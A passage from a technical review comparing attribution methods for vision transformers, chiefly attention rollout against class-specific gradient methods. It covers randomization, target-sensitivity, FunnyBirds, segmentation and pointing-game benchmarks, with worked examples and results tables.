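The Grad-CAM scores are doubtful for another reason. Cedro and Chlebus took the features from a normalization step in the last layer, after its attention. If the classification head used only the class token, the gradients there would be zero for every patch, as they probably were in Jia and colleagues' Grad-CAM control. In a separate test, shuffling the input pixels changed both ViTs' Grad-CAM maps by 0.000, which also suggests that something was wrong with the maps.

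Integrated Gradients did badly in the test by Stassin and colleagues, but Cedro and Chlebus found that its maps changed substantially when weights were randomized. The two studies used different images, randomized different parts of the network and scored the maps differently, so a method's result in one test does not easily carry over to another. Rollout has been evaluated in fewer of these tests than most methods.

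### Retraining a ViT to use the same features as people

Retraining a network for a different goal also changes its weights but, unlike randomization, leaves a working classifier. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) did this with the neural harmonizer, a method that trains a network both to classify ImageNet photographs and to produce gradient-based importance maps that resemble maps of the features people find important. The human maps come from ClickMe, a collection made for this purpose.

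For a ViT, agreement between the gradient maps and the human maps rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent. Rollout showed no such improvement. In the paper's appendix, the rollout maps have a correlation with the human maps of 0.38 for the harmonized ViT and 0.393 for the ordinary one.

Rollout may have missed a real change in how the network classifies images. The harmonizer trained the gradient maps directly, so their improvement was expected, but the network's behaviour also changed. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4 percent, and the harmonized ViT became more like people in how efficiently it recognized animals from only part of an image's important features.

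Alternatively, the network may have gathered information from the same places as before but used it differently. An unchanged rollout map would then be correct, if rollout is taken to map only the flow of information.

The two correlations cannot decide between these interpretations, because they do not show whether the rollout maps stayed the same. If two maps correlate with a third at *r*₁ and *r*₂, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere in the range

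$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If two sets of maps correlate with the same reference at 0.38 and 0.393, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.70 to almost 1. The harmonized network's rollout maps could therefore have been nearly identical to the old ones or very different from them. Comparing the two sets directly would show which.

### An experiment that would settle the question

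A conclusive randomization test for rollout would use a standard ViT with a class token and about a thousand photographs. It would need several copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, and at least ten randomized versions. Some of those should have newly drawn weights and others shuffled trained weights, because new weights can produce a flat map just by being small. Ten thousand comparisons would take a little over seven hours at the speed Stassin and colleagues reported for their randomization test, which was 2.63 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card.

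The comparison should use the 196 raw patch scores, before enlarging or rescaling the map. Rank correlation and the overlap of the top tenth of patches are suitable measures. Reporting *v* for every map would show which ones are nearly flat. Randomizing only the head and the last layer's values and MLP should leave the map unchanged, so any change would indicate a mistake in the software.

Further runs should randomize different kinds of weights separately. Randomizing the queries and keys of one layer at a time tests whether the map depends on the learned attention patterns. Randomizing only the values and MLPs of the earlier layers tests whether the map also depends on the features those layers compute.

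The similarity between a trained and a random network's maps means little without a baseline. Comparing two trained copies of the network on the same photograph shows how similar rollout maps are when both networks have learned the task. Comparing one trained network's maps of different photographs shows how much similarity comes from general tendencies, such as higher values near the centre of the picture. Some photographs should contain an object irrelevant to the task, so that trained and random networks can be expected to treat it differently. This addresses Yona and Greenfeld's objection.

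If a trained network and a random one produce maps of the same photograph that are no more alike than maps of different photographs, rollout depends strongly on the learned weights. If the two maps are almost as alike as those from two trained copies of the network, rollout mostly reflects the image and the architecture, and it would fail the test even as a map of information flow.

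## How to measure whether a map follows the target class

Changing the target class while keeping the image and network fixed takes less computation than randomizing the weights, which replaces the network, and it leaves the classifier working. Plain rollout gives the same map for every class because its formula does not include the class. Methods that do use the class need testing, since their maps for two classes may barely differ, or may differ and still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

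Researchers use three measures. The random logit test measures how similar the maps for two classes are. The predicted-versus-target deletion test checks whether a map improves when it explains the true class instead of the predicted one. Target sensitivity measures whether each map gives more weight to the parts that belong to its own class.

### The random logit test

Sixt and colleagues introduced this test in 2019, using 200 images for each of three convolutional networks. They made one map for an image's true class and another for a class drawn at random, then compared the two with SSIM. In the notation of Klotz and colleagues, the score is

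$$\mathrm{RL}(x) = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\Phi(x, f, c),\; \Phi(x, f, c')\big)$$

where *Φ* is the explanation method, *f* is the network, and *c* and *c′* are the two classes. A low score means that the maps differ.

Rollout always scores exactly 1 because its maps for the two classes are identical. In every window, the maps have the same mean and variance, and their covariance equals their variance, so both fractions in the SSIM formula are 1. Any other value would indicate a software error. Random noise generated separately for each class scores close to 0, which is an excellent result on this measure.

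Maps for two classes can be highly correlated even when both are correct. Suppose a dog's body adds 4 to a classifier's "husky" logit, its ears add 2 and its tail adds 1, while the same parts add 4, 1 and 2 to the "malamute" logit. Maps of these contributions are right for both breeds, but their correlation is 0.79 because the body contributes the most to both logits. Klotz and colleagues describe a similar problem in satellite images, where a third class can supply evidence for both classes being compared and dominate both maps.

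If the second class is drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is usually absent from the photograph. The test then compares a map of strong evidence with a map of weak evidence, and rescaling can make them equally bright. The result shows little about whether a method can separate two objects in the same photograph.

Averaging can distort the scores too. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, ran the test on 1,000 ImageNet images with a pyramid vision transformer, which represents the image more finely than a standard ViT. Their method, PullbackAscent, changes the image over five steps to raise the target logit, treating the attention weights as fixed, and uses the total change as its map. Its maps for two classes had an average similarity of 0.121, compared with 0.008 for Integrated Gradients, which makes PullbackAscent look less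 class-specific.

But the scores for individual images can be positive or negative, and these cancel in the average. The standard deviations were 0.11 for PullbackAscent and 0.33 for Integrated Gradients, so the typical score for a single image, ignoring the sign, was about 0.16 and 0.33 respectively. Satkiewicz and colleagues also warn that a high score may partly reflect visual features that two classes share. In their examples, PullbackAscent draws ostrich-like necks and beaks into photographs that contain no ostrich, so its maps depend on the class.

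### Deletion with the predicted and the true class

A deletion test can show whether the class makes a map more useful. For their 2021 conference paper, Chefer and colleagues ran this test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the true class. They removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels, starting with those the map scored highest, and recorded ViT-Base's accuracy as they did so. *LeGrad* (2025), which introduces a newer gradient method, repeated the comparison.

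The table gives the area under the accuracy curve in percent, where lower is better.

| Method | Chefer and colleagues: predicted class | Chefer and colleagues: true class | *LeGrad*: predicted class | *LeGrad*: true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.05 | not given | 20.06 | 20.06 |
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | not given | 24.01 | 24.01 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 19.64 | 19.82 | 19.80 |
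| Grad-CAM on last-layer attention | 34.06 | 33.56 | 33.54 | 34.05 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.03 | 16.04 | 17.01 | 16.36 |
| LeGrad | not tested | not tested | 15.20 | 14.13 |

Chefer and colleagues left out rollout's score for the true class because rollout produces the same map for the true class as for the predicted class. *LeGrad* reports both scores, and they are identical. They are also identical for SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, where both are 25.74. Partial LRP starts from the target class but does not pass relevance all the way back to the input, and its score barely improves when the true class is used instead of the predicted one.

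The two conditions can differ only on images that the network gets wrong. On all other images the predicted class is the true class, so the maps are the same. If *a* is the network's accuracy on intact images and *G* is the improvement in the score, then

$$G = (1 - a)\,G_{\text{wrong}}$$

where *G*<sub>wrong</sub> is the improvement on the misclassified images. If the network were right 80 percent of the time, the improvement from 17.03 to 16.04 would correspond to about 5 points on the images it got wrong. The small differences in the table can therefore hide substantial effects.

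The improvement arises, for example, when a photograph of a cat and a dog has the label "cat" but the network classifies it as "dog". Deleting patches according to the "dog" map removes the dog first. The network may then switch to "cat", which raises its accuracy and worsens the map's score. Deleting patches according to the "cat" map removes the cat first, and the network stays wrong.

The two papers disagree about whether naming the true class helps Grad-CAM. They report nearly the same scores but in opposite columns, so one table may have its columns reversed. When the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first, both papers report an improvement from about 41.5 to 42.0 (higher is better in this test).

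An improvement also does not show that the map is good. On SigLIP, a version of Grad-CAM improved more than any other method, from 35.10 to 33.50 (lower is better), but still did much worse than rollout, which scored 25.74. Its map responded to the class but still did a poor job of identifying which pixels mattered.

### Synthetic birds with removable parts

Neither test shows directly whether a map highlights the right parts for each class, because photographs don't come with a record of which parts the network uses. To address this, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a collection of artificial bird images. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, and chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. They then rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects.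 A human expert identified 97.4 percent of the test birds correctly.

Because the birds are computer models, the team can render the same scene without the beak or the tail. They also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images, and trained the network to count as correct every species that has all the remaining parts. The network has therefore seen birds with missing parts during training, and the team doesn't have to choose a fill for deleted patches.

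To compare a map with the network's behaviour, Hesse and colleagues add up the map's values inside the slightly enlarged outline of each part. Their single-deletion score then compares these five totals with the drop in the true class's logit when each part is missing:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Here *ρ*<sub>n</sub> is the Spearman rank correlation for image *n*, and *N* is the number of images. The formula converts correlations from −1 to 1 into scores from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 means the average correlation is zero.

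Rollout scored 0.76 on a ViT-B/16 and Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.74. Doubling each score and subtracting 1 gives mean rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.48. With five parts, a map that swaps the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth has a correlation of 0.5. Training the ViT a second time changed the single-deletion scores of two other methods by 0.017 and 0.031, so the difference of 0.02 between rollout and Chefer and colleagues' method is probably not meaningful.

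Rollout can do this well because the test uses only the true class and each image contains a single bird. The background objects also had almost no effect on the network's output. A map of where the class token's information came from can therefore closely resemble a map of the evidence for the true species.

### Target sensitivity

For target sensitivity, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species for each test image. Each shares exactly two parts with the bird in the image, and the two pairs do not overlap. For example, species 1 might have the same beak and tail, and species 2 the same wings and feet. A good map for species 1 should give more weight to the beak and tail than the map for species 2 does, and less weight to the wings and feet:

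$$\mathrm{TS} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\big[P_1(e_1) > P_1(e_2)\big] + \big[P_2(e_1) < P_2(e_2)\big]\Big)$$

*e*₁ and *e*₂ are the maps for the two species, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the total weights a map gives to the parts of species 1 and species 2. A square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The team uses only images in which removing the parts of species 1 lowers the logit for species 1 more than removing the parts of species 2 does, and the reverse holds for species 2, so the network itself must rely on the right parts.

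Suppose the map for species 1 gives 0.5 to the beak and tail and 0.2 to the wings and feet, while the map for species 2 gives 0.3 to the beak and tail and 0.4 to the wings and feet. Both inequalities hold, so the image scores 1. If the method swapped the two maps, the image would score 0, even though the maps would differ just as much.

For random maps that depend on the class, each inequality is true half the time, so the average is 0.5. Target sensitivity can therefore detect noise that would pass the random logit test. But it doesn't measure how much the maps differ, so two nearly identical maps can still score 1.

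| Maps for the two classes | Similarity in the random logit test | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Each highlights its own class's parts | low | 1 |
| Each highlights the other class's parts | low | 0 |
| Independent random noise | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| Nearly the same, with tiny differences in the right direction | about 1 | 1 |
| Exactly the same, as in rollout | 1 | cannot be computed |

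Scaling a map can also change the score. If every value in the example's map for species 1 were tripled, its totals would be 1.5 and 0.6. The second inequality would then fail, and the score would drop to 0.5, even though the map would still highlight the same regions.

The next table gives the results for ViT-B/16. *LeGrad* added the last row in 2025, using the network that Hesse and colleagues had published.

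| Method | Target sensitivity | Single deletion | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| RISE | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Rollout | 0 (not computed) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
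| LeGrad | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Rollout's 0 for target sensitivity is a placeholder. Hesse and colleagues explain in their appendix that they cannot compute this score for rollout because it does not make maps for a particular class. Their table also gives LIME a placeholder 0 for single deletion, because LIME only marks regions as important or not and so has no part scores to rank. A real 0 for single deletion would mean a perfectly reversed ranking on every image.

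Rollout's two maps are identical, so the formula would also give 0, but only because its inequalities are strict. Counting ties as half would give 0.5. Neither score would mean that rollout systematically highlights the wrong species' parts, as a 0 without ties would.

The placeholder greatly lowers rollout's overall rating. Hesse and colleagues average three scores: single deletion, target sensitivity, and completeness, which measures whether a map finds all the relevant parts and no irrelevant ones. Rollout averages 0.52, against 0.86 for Chefer and colleagues' method. Without target sensitivity, the averages would be about 0.79 and 0.82.

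The remaining difference comes from completeness, where rollout scored 0.81 and Chefer and colleagues' method 0.90. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that a map marked as important, the ViT's prediction stayed the same for 80 percent of images with rollout and 92 percent with Chefer and colleagues' method. When they removed those parts, the prediction changed for 82 percent with rollout and 89 percent with Chefer and colleagues' method. These differences are no larger than the variation between two training runs, which reached 12 or 13 percentage points for other methods on the same tests.

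Grad-CAM gives the clearest example of a map that changes with the class but points to the wrong parts. Its target sensitivity on the ViT was 0.48, about what random maps would get. It scored 0.93 and 0.78 on two convolutional networks, so the problem probably comes from adapting it to a ViT. The true rate of correct choices could be slightly higher than 0.48. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so two maps can both be blank over a part, and the formula counts that tie as a failure.

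The signs of Integrated Gradients attributions carry information about the class. Taking absolute values lowered target sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.74 on the ViT and also lowered it on both convolutional networks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative values help to identify regions that do not belong to the class.

### Weighting attention by class gradients

Most class-specific versions of rollout multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the target logit rises when that weight increases. The class-specific method in *There is More to Attention* replaces the attention matrix *A* of each head in each layer with

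$$I + \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A} \odot A$$

where *y*<sub>c</sub> is the logit of the target class and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Only the gradient depends on the class.

In layer 2 of the dog and cat example, the gradients for "dog" are 3 for the dog patch and −1 for the cat patch. Multiplying them by the attention weights gives the patches' contributions to the logit, 0.6 and −0.4. Many methods then set negative values to zero, which leaves 0.6 for the dog patch and 0 for the cat patch. For "cat", the gradients are −2 and 2, and the same steps give 0 for the dog patch and 0.8 for the cat patch.

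Chefer and colleagues' first method multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. Their second, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), drops the relevance step and gets very similar results. Its score in *LeGrad*'s deletion test also improves from 17.30 to 16.75 when it uses the true class. LeGrad uses only positive gradients and averages them over the layers.

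Gradient weighting can change what the rollout product does. Let *G*₁ and *G*₂ be the weighted attention matrices of two layers. Then

$$(I + G_2)(I + G_1) = I + G_1 + G_2 + G_2 G_1$$

If the entries of *G*₁ and *G*₂ are small, the last term is much smaller than the others. The map is then close to a sum over layers and barely reflects the paths through intermediate tokens that rollout traces.

Chefer and colleagues tested how much each part of their method contributes. The full method had a deletion score of 17.03, compared with 20.05 for plain rollout. Using only the last layer gave 18.01, and keeping all layers but replacing the gradient with the attention weight gave 18.23. The gradient thus accounts for about 1.2 of the 3 points by which the method beats rollout.

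### Photographs with two classes

An image with objects from two classes is a harder test, because one ranking of the patches has to serve both. *What Helps—and What Hurts* tested this in 2026 on photographs with two labelled classes from VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday scenes. Its method, BiCAM, keeps both positive and negative contributions. The score for patch *j* and class *c* is

$$M_j = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha_{h,j}^{(l)}\,\big(v_{h,j}^{(l)} \cdot w_{c,h}^{(l)}\big)$$

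where *α* is the class token's attention to the patch, *v* is the patch's value vector, and *w* is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention output at the class token. This formula restores two things that rollout omits, the value vectors and the sign. For layer 2 of the dog and cat example, it gives each patch's true contribution to both logits. In practice BiCAM first makes the attention weights more even, so its values would differ somewhat.

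BiCAM adds up the last eight of the ViT's twelve layers instead of multiplying them. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the signs are reversed in the map for "zebra".

The table gives the paper's faithfulness score, which combines both orders of removal. Higher is better.

| Method | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes | ImageNet |
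|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.148 | 0.181 | 0.269 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.403 | 0.398 | 0.340 |
| AG-CAM | 0.427 | 0.414 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.463 | 0.441 | 0.382 |

On ImageNet, where most photographs have one main object, BiCAM scored 1.4 times as high as rollout. On two-class VOC images, it scored 3.1 times as high. Removing the highest-ranked patches first on VOC gave an area under the curve of 0.714 for rollout and 0.469 for BiCAM. We would expect rollout's larger area if many of its highest-ranked patches were on the other object.

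The three class-specific methods differ considerably in design, but all score between 0.40 and 0.46 on VOC, far above rollout. Layer choice does not explain BiCAM's lead over rollout either. BiCAM scored 0.475 with all twelve layers and 0.350 with only the last, which is still more than twice rollout's score.

The scores are not quite comparable across columns because VOC and COCO have far fewer classes than ImageNet. The tests replaced removed patches with zeros, and a different fill could change the results. BiCAM's negative values describe the effect of a very small change to the network's internal vectors, which may not match the effect of removing the region.

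Another control would be to delete patches in the order given by the "zebra" map while measuring the score for "tusker", to show how much the class itself contributes to BiCAM's advantage over rollout. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come mainly from using the right class. If most of it remained, the value vectors or the way of combining layers would better explain it.

### Subtracting the maps of other classes

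Gradient weighting explains one logit at a time, so evidence that supports several classes still appears in each of their maps. Class contrast removes this shared evidence. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested a version that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022. It subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps from the map for target class *t*:

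$$\phi^t_{\text{contrast}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

where *p* is the network's probability for a class. The more probable a rival class is, the more its map counts. For the husky and the malamute, with no other class in contention, the body drops out. The contrastive map for "husky" is 0 for the body, +1 for the ears and −1 for the tail, and the map for "malamute" has the opposite signs.

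For many gradient methods, there is no need to make a map for every class. Differentiating the softmax probability with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s \nabla y_s\Big)$$

where *y* is a logit. The part in large brackets is the contrastive map, so starting from the probability instead of the logit produces it directly, up to a constant factor. Contrast cannot rescue plain rollout, because the weights *α* add up to 1 and the identical maps cancel.

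Eriksson and colleagues first checked the method on a convolutional network that classifies birds, using images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. On average, that species had 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that supported it raised its share to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.759 with the contrastive version. The team notes that this result is partly due to how the contrastive map is made, since it is computed from the same probabilities that the test measures.

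They then applied contrast to gradient-weighted rollout on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on food photographs, taking gradients from the probability and keeping negative values. In one photograph, where "pad thai" and a rice dish were about equally likely, ordinary gradient-weighted rollout highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other. The contrastive version separated them in more detail. They also tried Grad-CAM on ViTs and found that most maps seemed unrelated to the image, which fits Grad-CAM's low target sensitivity on FunnyBirds.

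Keeping negative values creates a problem for rollout because multiplying two negative links gives a positive path. A patch could therefore appear to support a class through two connections that each count against that class. Eriksson and colleagues judged the ViT maps only by eye, so they did not measure how often this happens. Running the contrastive version on FunnyBirds would produce a target sensitivity score to compare with the 0.95 for Chefer and colleagues' method.

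Contrast made little difference when one class dominated. In a photograph where the other likely foods each had a probability of about 0.05, the ordinary and contrastive maps looked similar. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the maps of many unlikely classes tend to cancel one another, leaving little to subtract. They still see a use for contrast when the network is confidently wrong, because comparing the wrong class directly with the correct one could show which regions contributed to the error.

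## What segmentation and pointing tests show

A localization test compares a map with a mask, box or point that a person has drawn to mark an object. Rollout scores well on the best-known localization test for ViTs, ahead of some methods that use the target class. This is possible because a map scores well on most localization tests if it highlights the object, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

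### Scoring a map against a mask

Suppose a photograph consists of 16 patches and a dog covers four of them. A map gives the dog patches scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Two background patches score 1.0 and 0.7, and the other ten score 0.1.

Segmentation tests turn the map into a yes-or-no mask by marking every patch that scores above a threshold. If the threshold is the mean score, 0.325, the mask marks three of the four dog patches and two of the twelve background patches. Pixel accuracy is the share of the picture labeled correctly, here 13 of 16 patches (three dog and ten background), or 0.81.

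Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two regions share by the area they cover together. For the dog it is 3/(3 + 2 + 1) = 0.50, and for the background it is 10/(10 + 2 + 1) = 0.77. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of the two, 0.63. A mask that marks nothing would still get a pixel accuracy of 0.75 and an mIoU of 0.375.

Average precision needs no threshold. It goes through the patches from the highest score down and, at each dog patch, records what share of the patches so far belong to the dog. The dog patches come second, third, fifth and sixth, so

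$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{5} + \frac{4}{6}\right) = 0.61$$

Papers usually report the mean over all images, abbreviated mAP.

The pointing game uses only the map's maximum. As Selvaraju and colleagues describe it, the tester names an object in the picture, makes a map for it and counts a hit if the maximum lies on that object. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. The example map misses because its maximum is in the background. An energy-based version measures the share of the map's total that lies on the object, which is 2.5/5.2 = 0.48 for the example map.

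The grid pointing game joins pictures of different classes into one image and makes a map for each class. The score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the picture of its own class.

### One labelled object per picture

Chefer and colleagues ran the best-known segmentation test in 2021, on a ViT-Base. They used ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 images in 445 categories, with the objects outlined, and they thresholded each map at its mean. All scores are percentages.

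| Method | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Last-layer attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Their own method | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Rollout beat Grad-CAM by 14.6 points of mIoU, although Grad-CAM uses the target class and rollout cannot. This result alone shows that the test does not establish class specificity. The masks separate only foreground from background, and the test never compares maps for two classes on the same image, so a method that gives the same map for "dog" and "flute" is not penalized.

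A class-agnostic map can do well here, as on FunnyBirds, because one labelled object usually dominates the picture and the class token probably takes in most of its information from that object. The mask for the correct answer is then also the mask for the main object in the picture.

Chefer and colleagues' method did better than rollout, but about two thirds of its lead may have little to do with the target class. When they replaced the gradient with the plain attention weight, mIoU fell only from 61.95 to 59.88, still 4.5 points above rollout. That variant keeps the relevance scores, which start from the target class, but the same paper found that maps based on relevance alone hardly change with the class.

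The lead also disappeared when Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, later repeated the segmentation test on images with small, deliberately misleading pixel changes. Rollout and Chefer and colleagues' method both had an mIoU of 0.52 on a ViT. On DeiT, a ViT with a more data-efficient training recipe, rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.48 against 0.46. One possible reason is that such an attack pushes the network towards a wrong class, and a gradient-weighted map then shifts towards that class too.

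The choice of threshold can also change the ranking. *LeGrad* ran the test on OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, and named each object with a prompt such as "A photo of a dog". It scaled the maps to between 0 and 1 and marked everything above 0.5. Rollout now scored below Grad-CAM on mIoU (40.64 against 44.50), but it was still ahead on mAP, which involves no threshold (74.47 against 70.30). The network and the Grad-CAM layer also differed from those in the 2021 test, but the mAP scores suggest that much of the reversal came from the threshold.

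### Pointing games on vision transformers

Few published pointing-game results for ViTs include rollout. The clearest come from Nishankar and colleagues, who tested 13 methods in August 2026 on 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, which has detailed object masks. They drew the smallest upright box around each object and counted a hit if the map's maximum fell inside the box.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Pointing game | Energy on the exact mask |
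|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | not computed |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | not computed |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.87 | not computed |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 |

AttnLRP is a version of LRP with special rules for attention, and Grad-CAM++ weights each location separately using higher-order derivatives. The random score is high because the boxes cover 59 percent of the picture on average. Rollout scored only 0.03 above random, which is about two standard errors with 1,000 images. Grad-CAM scored about four fifths of the way from the random score to a perfect score.

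Even a perfect score means little with boxes this large. On Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, Grad-CAM's maximum was inside the box in every image, but only 51 percent of the map's total was on the object itself. No method put more than 60 percent on the object for any of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer the energy-based score.

They did not compute that score for rollout, but another of their measurements puts an upper bound on it. Rollout had a sparseness of 0.126 on a scale like the Gini coefficient, where 0 means a completely flat map. A region's share of a map's total can exceed its share of the area by at most the Gini coefficient. If both measurements use the same maps, rollout's energy score is at most 0.18 + 0.126, or about 0.31, which is level with the plain gradient.

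Rollout does well on segmentation but almost no better than chance at pointing. The two studies used different trained networks, and the scores also depend on different properties of the map. In the 16-patch example, one bright background patch makes the map fail the pointing game but has little effect on the mIoU, which is 0.63. The segmentation test marks every patch above the mean, so the general level of a flat map doesn't affect the mIoU, but it does lower the energy score.

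Other recent papers test newer methods but not rollout. *DAVE* (2026) runs both the grid pointing game and the energy-based pointing game on ViTs, and compares LeGrad, AttnLRP, Chefer and colleagues' method, and three gradient methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the ordinary pointing game to measure plausibility, meaning agreement with human annotations, and reports a separate score for a subset of difficult images. The separate score is useful because a method can get most of the easy images right just by pointing near the middle.

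### Naming one object among several

OpenImages V7 is harder because its everyday scenes contain many kinds of object. The part that *LeGrad* used has 36,702 images and 5,827 labels. Annotators marked points as on a given object (positive) or off it (negative), instead of outlining the object. *LeGrad* makes a map for each class present in an image, scales it to between 0 and 1 and marks everything above 0.5. It then computes p-mIoU, which is IoU over the annotated points instead of over pixels.

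Suppose a basket has five positive and five negative points, and the marked region contains three positive points and one negative point. The IoU is 3/(5 + 1), or 50 percent.

*LeGrad* ran this test on SigLIP as well as OpenCLIP. SigLIP has no class token. After the last layer, an attention pooler combines the patches in one extra step:

$$z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q\,(W_K Z)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) W_V Z$$

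Here *Z* holds the final patch vectors, *q* is a learned query shared by all images, and *W*<sub>K</sub> and *W*<sub>V</sub> are learned matrices. The dot product of *z* with a text vector measures how well the image matches the text. The table gives p-mIoU in percent. CheferCAM is Chefer and colleagues' second method.

| Method | SigLIP B/16 | OpenCLIP B/16 | OpenCLIP L/14 | OpenCLIP H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
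| Rollout | 0.07 | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 |
| Raw attention | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| CheferCAM | 1.94 | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.97 | 8.72 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| LeGrad | 25.40 | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 |

Rollout's score of 0.07 percent in the SigLIP column is too low to be explained by its inability to follow the named class. A map that highlighted every object, whatever its class, would cover the positive points of each named object and be penalized only for covering the other objects. A map scores near zero only if it misses almost all the positive points.

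Background tokens with very high attention are a more likely cause. *LeGrad* reports that raw attention often highlights a few isolated spots in the background, and links this to Darcet and colleagues' finding that ViTs store information about the whole image in a few uninformative patches. After scaling, one such spot can push everything else below the threshold.

Suppose one background patch in a 196-patch map scores 10, the 50 patches of the object score 1 each, and the remaining 145 score 0.2. Scaling gives the background patch a value of 1 and the object patches about 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 marks only the background patch, so the IoU for the object is 0. The mean of the original scores is 0.45, so a threshold at the mean marks the whole object and the background patch, for an IoU of 0.98. The same map can therefore fail on OpenImages V7 but do well under the rule that Chefer and colleagues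 used.

CheferCAM keeps some of these spots because it multiplies attention weights by gradients. LeGrad uses only the gradients, which are close to zero at those tokens.

A correction for SigLIP probably lowered rollout's score further. *LeGrad*'s supplement reports that the maps from all methods had bright background regions that stayed the same for every prompt. *LeGrad* therefore computed a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and erased every location where that map exceeded 0.8. Rollout produces the same map for this prompt as for any object. If the correction was applied to all methods, as the supplement implies, it erased every location where the rollout map itself exceeded 0.8, including its maximum. Only values between 0.5 and 0.8 could then count. The same would happen to raw attention, which also scored close to zero.

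SigLIP also has no class token, and rollout normally takes its map from the class token's row. The supplement explains how the team adapted raw attention and CheferCAM to the pooler, but states that rollout needed no change. If the software took the first row, it produced a map for the top-left patch.

OpenCLIP has a class token, so its results are easier to interpret. Rollout and Grad-CAM score nearly the same on the B/16 model (8.75 and 8.72), and rollout scores higher on the two larger models. Grad-CAM uses the class and shows the same 40-point gap to LeGrad as rollout does, so class-blindness cannot explain most of rollout's gap. How a method treats high-attention background tokens and how its values spread between 0 and 1 probably matter more.

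In OpenImages V7, the target is one named object among several, which is not the case in ImageNet-Segmentation. But the published scores do not distinguish maps that highlight the wrong object from maps that highlight nothing relevant. Mehri et al. (2025), in *LibraGrad*, directly examine whether maps highlight the wrong object, using photographs of different animals together. They report that existing methods often struggle to tell the animals apart, and their evidence for this is a set of example maps.

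### Accurate classifiers with poorly placed maps

In May 2026, Cedro and Chlebus tested whether better classifiers have better-placed maps. They used 11 networks, including two ViTs, and three collections with expert masks: chest X-rays with signs of COVID-19, pet photographs, and chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Their five explanation methods did not include rollout.

Relevance rank accuracy, one of their two scores, selects as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contains and measures the share that lie inside the mask. A random map scores the mask's share of the picture on average, which gives a baseline for each collection. The table compares this baseline with the lowest and highest scores among the five methods. It also gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random positive image above a random negative one.

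| Images | Random map | ViT-B/16: AUC | ViT-B/16: localization | ViT-L/16: AUC | ViT-L/16: localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 1.00 | 0.195–0.302 | 0.99 | 0.203–0.290 |
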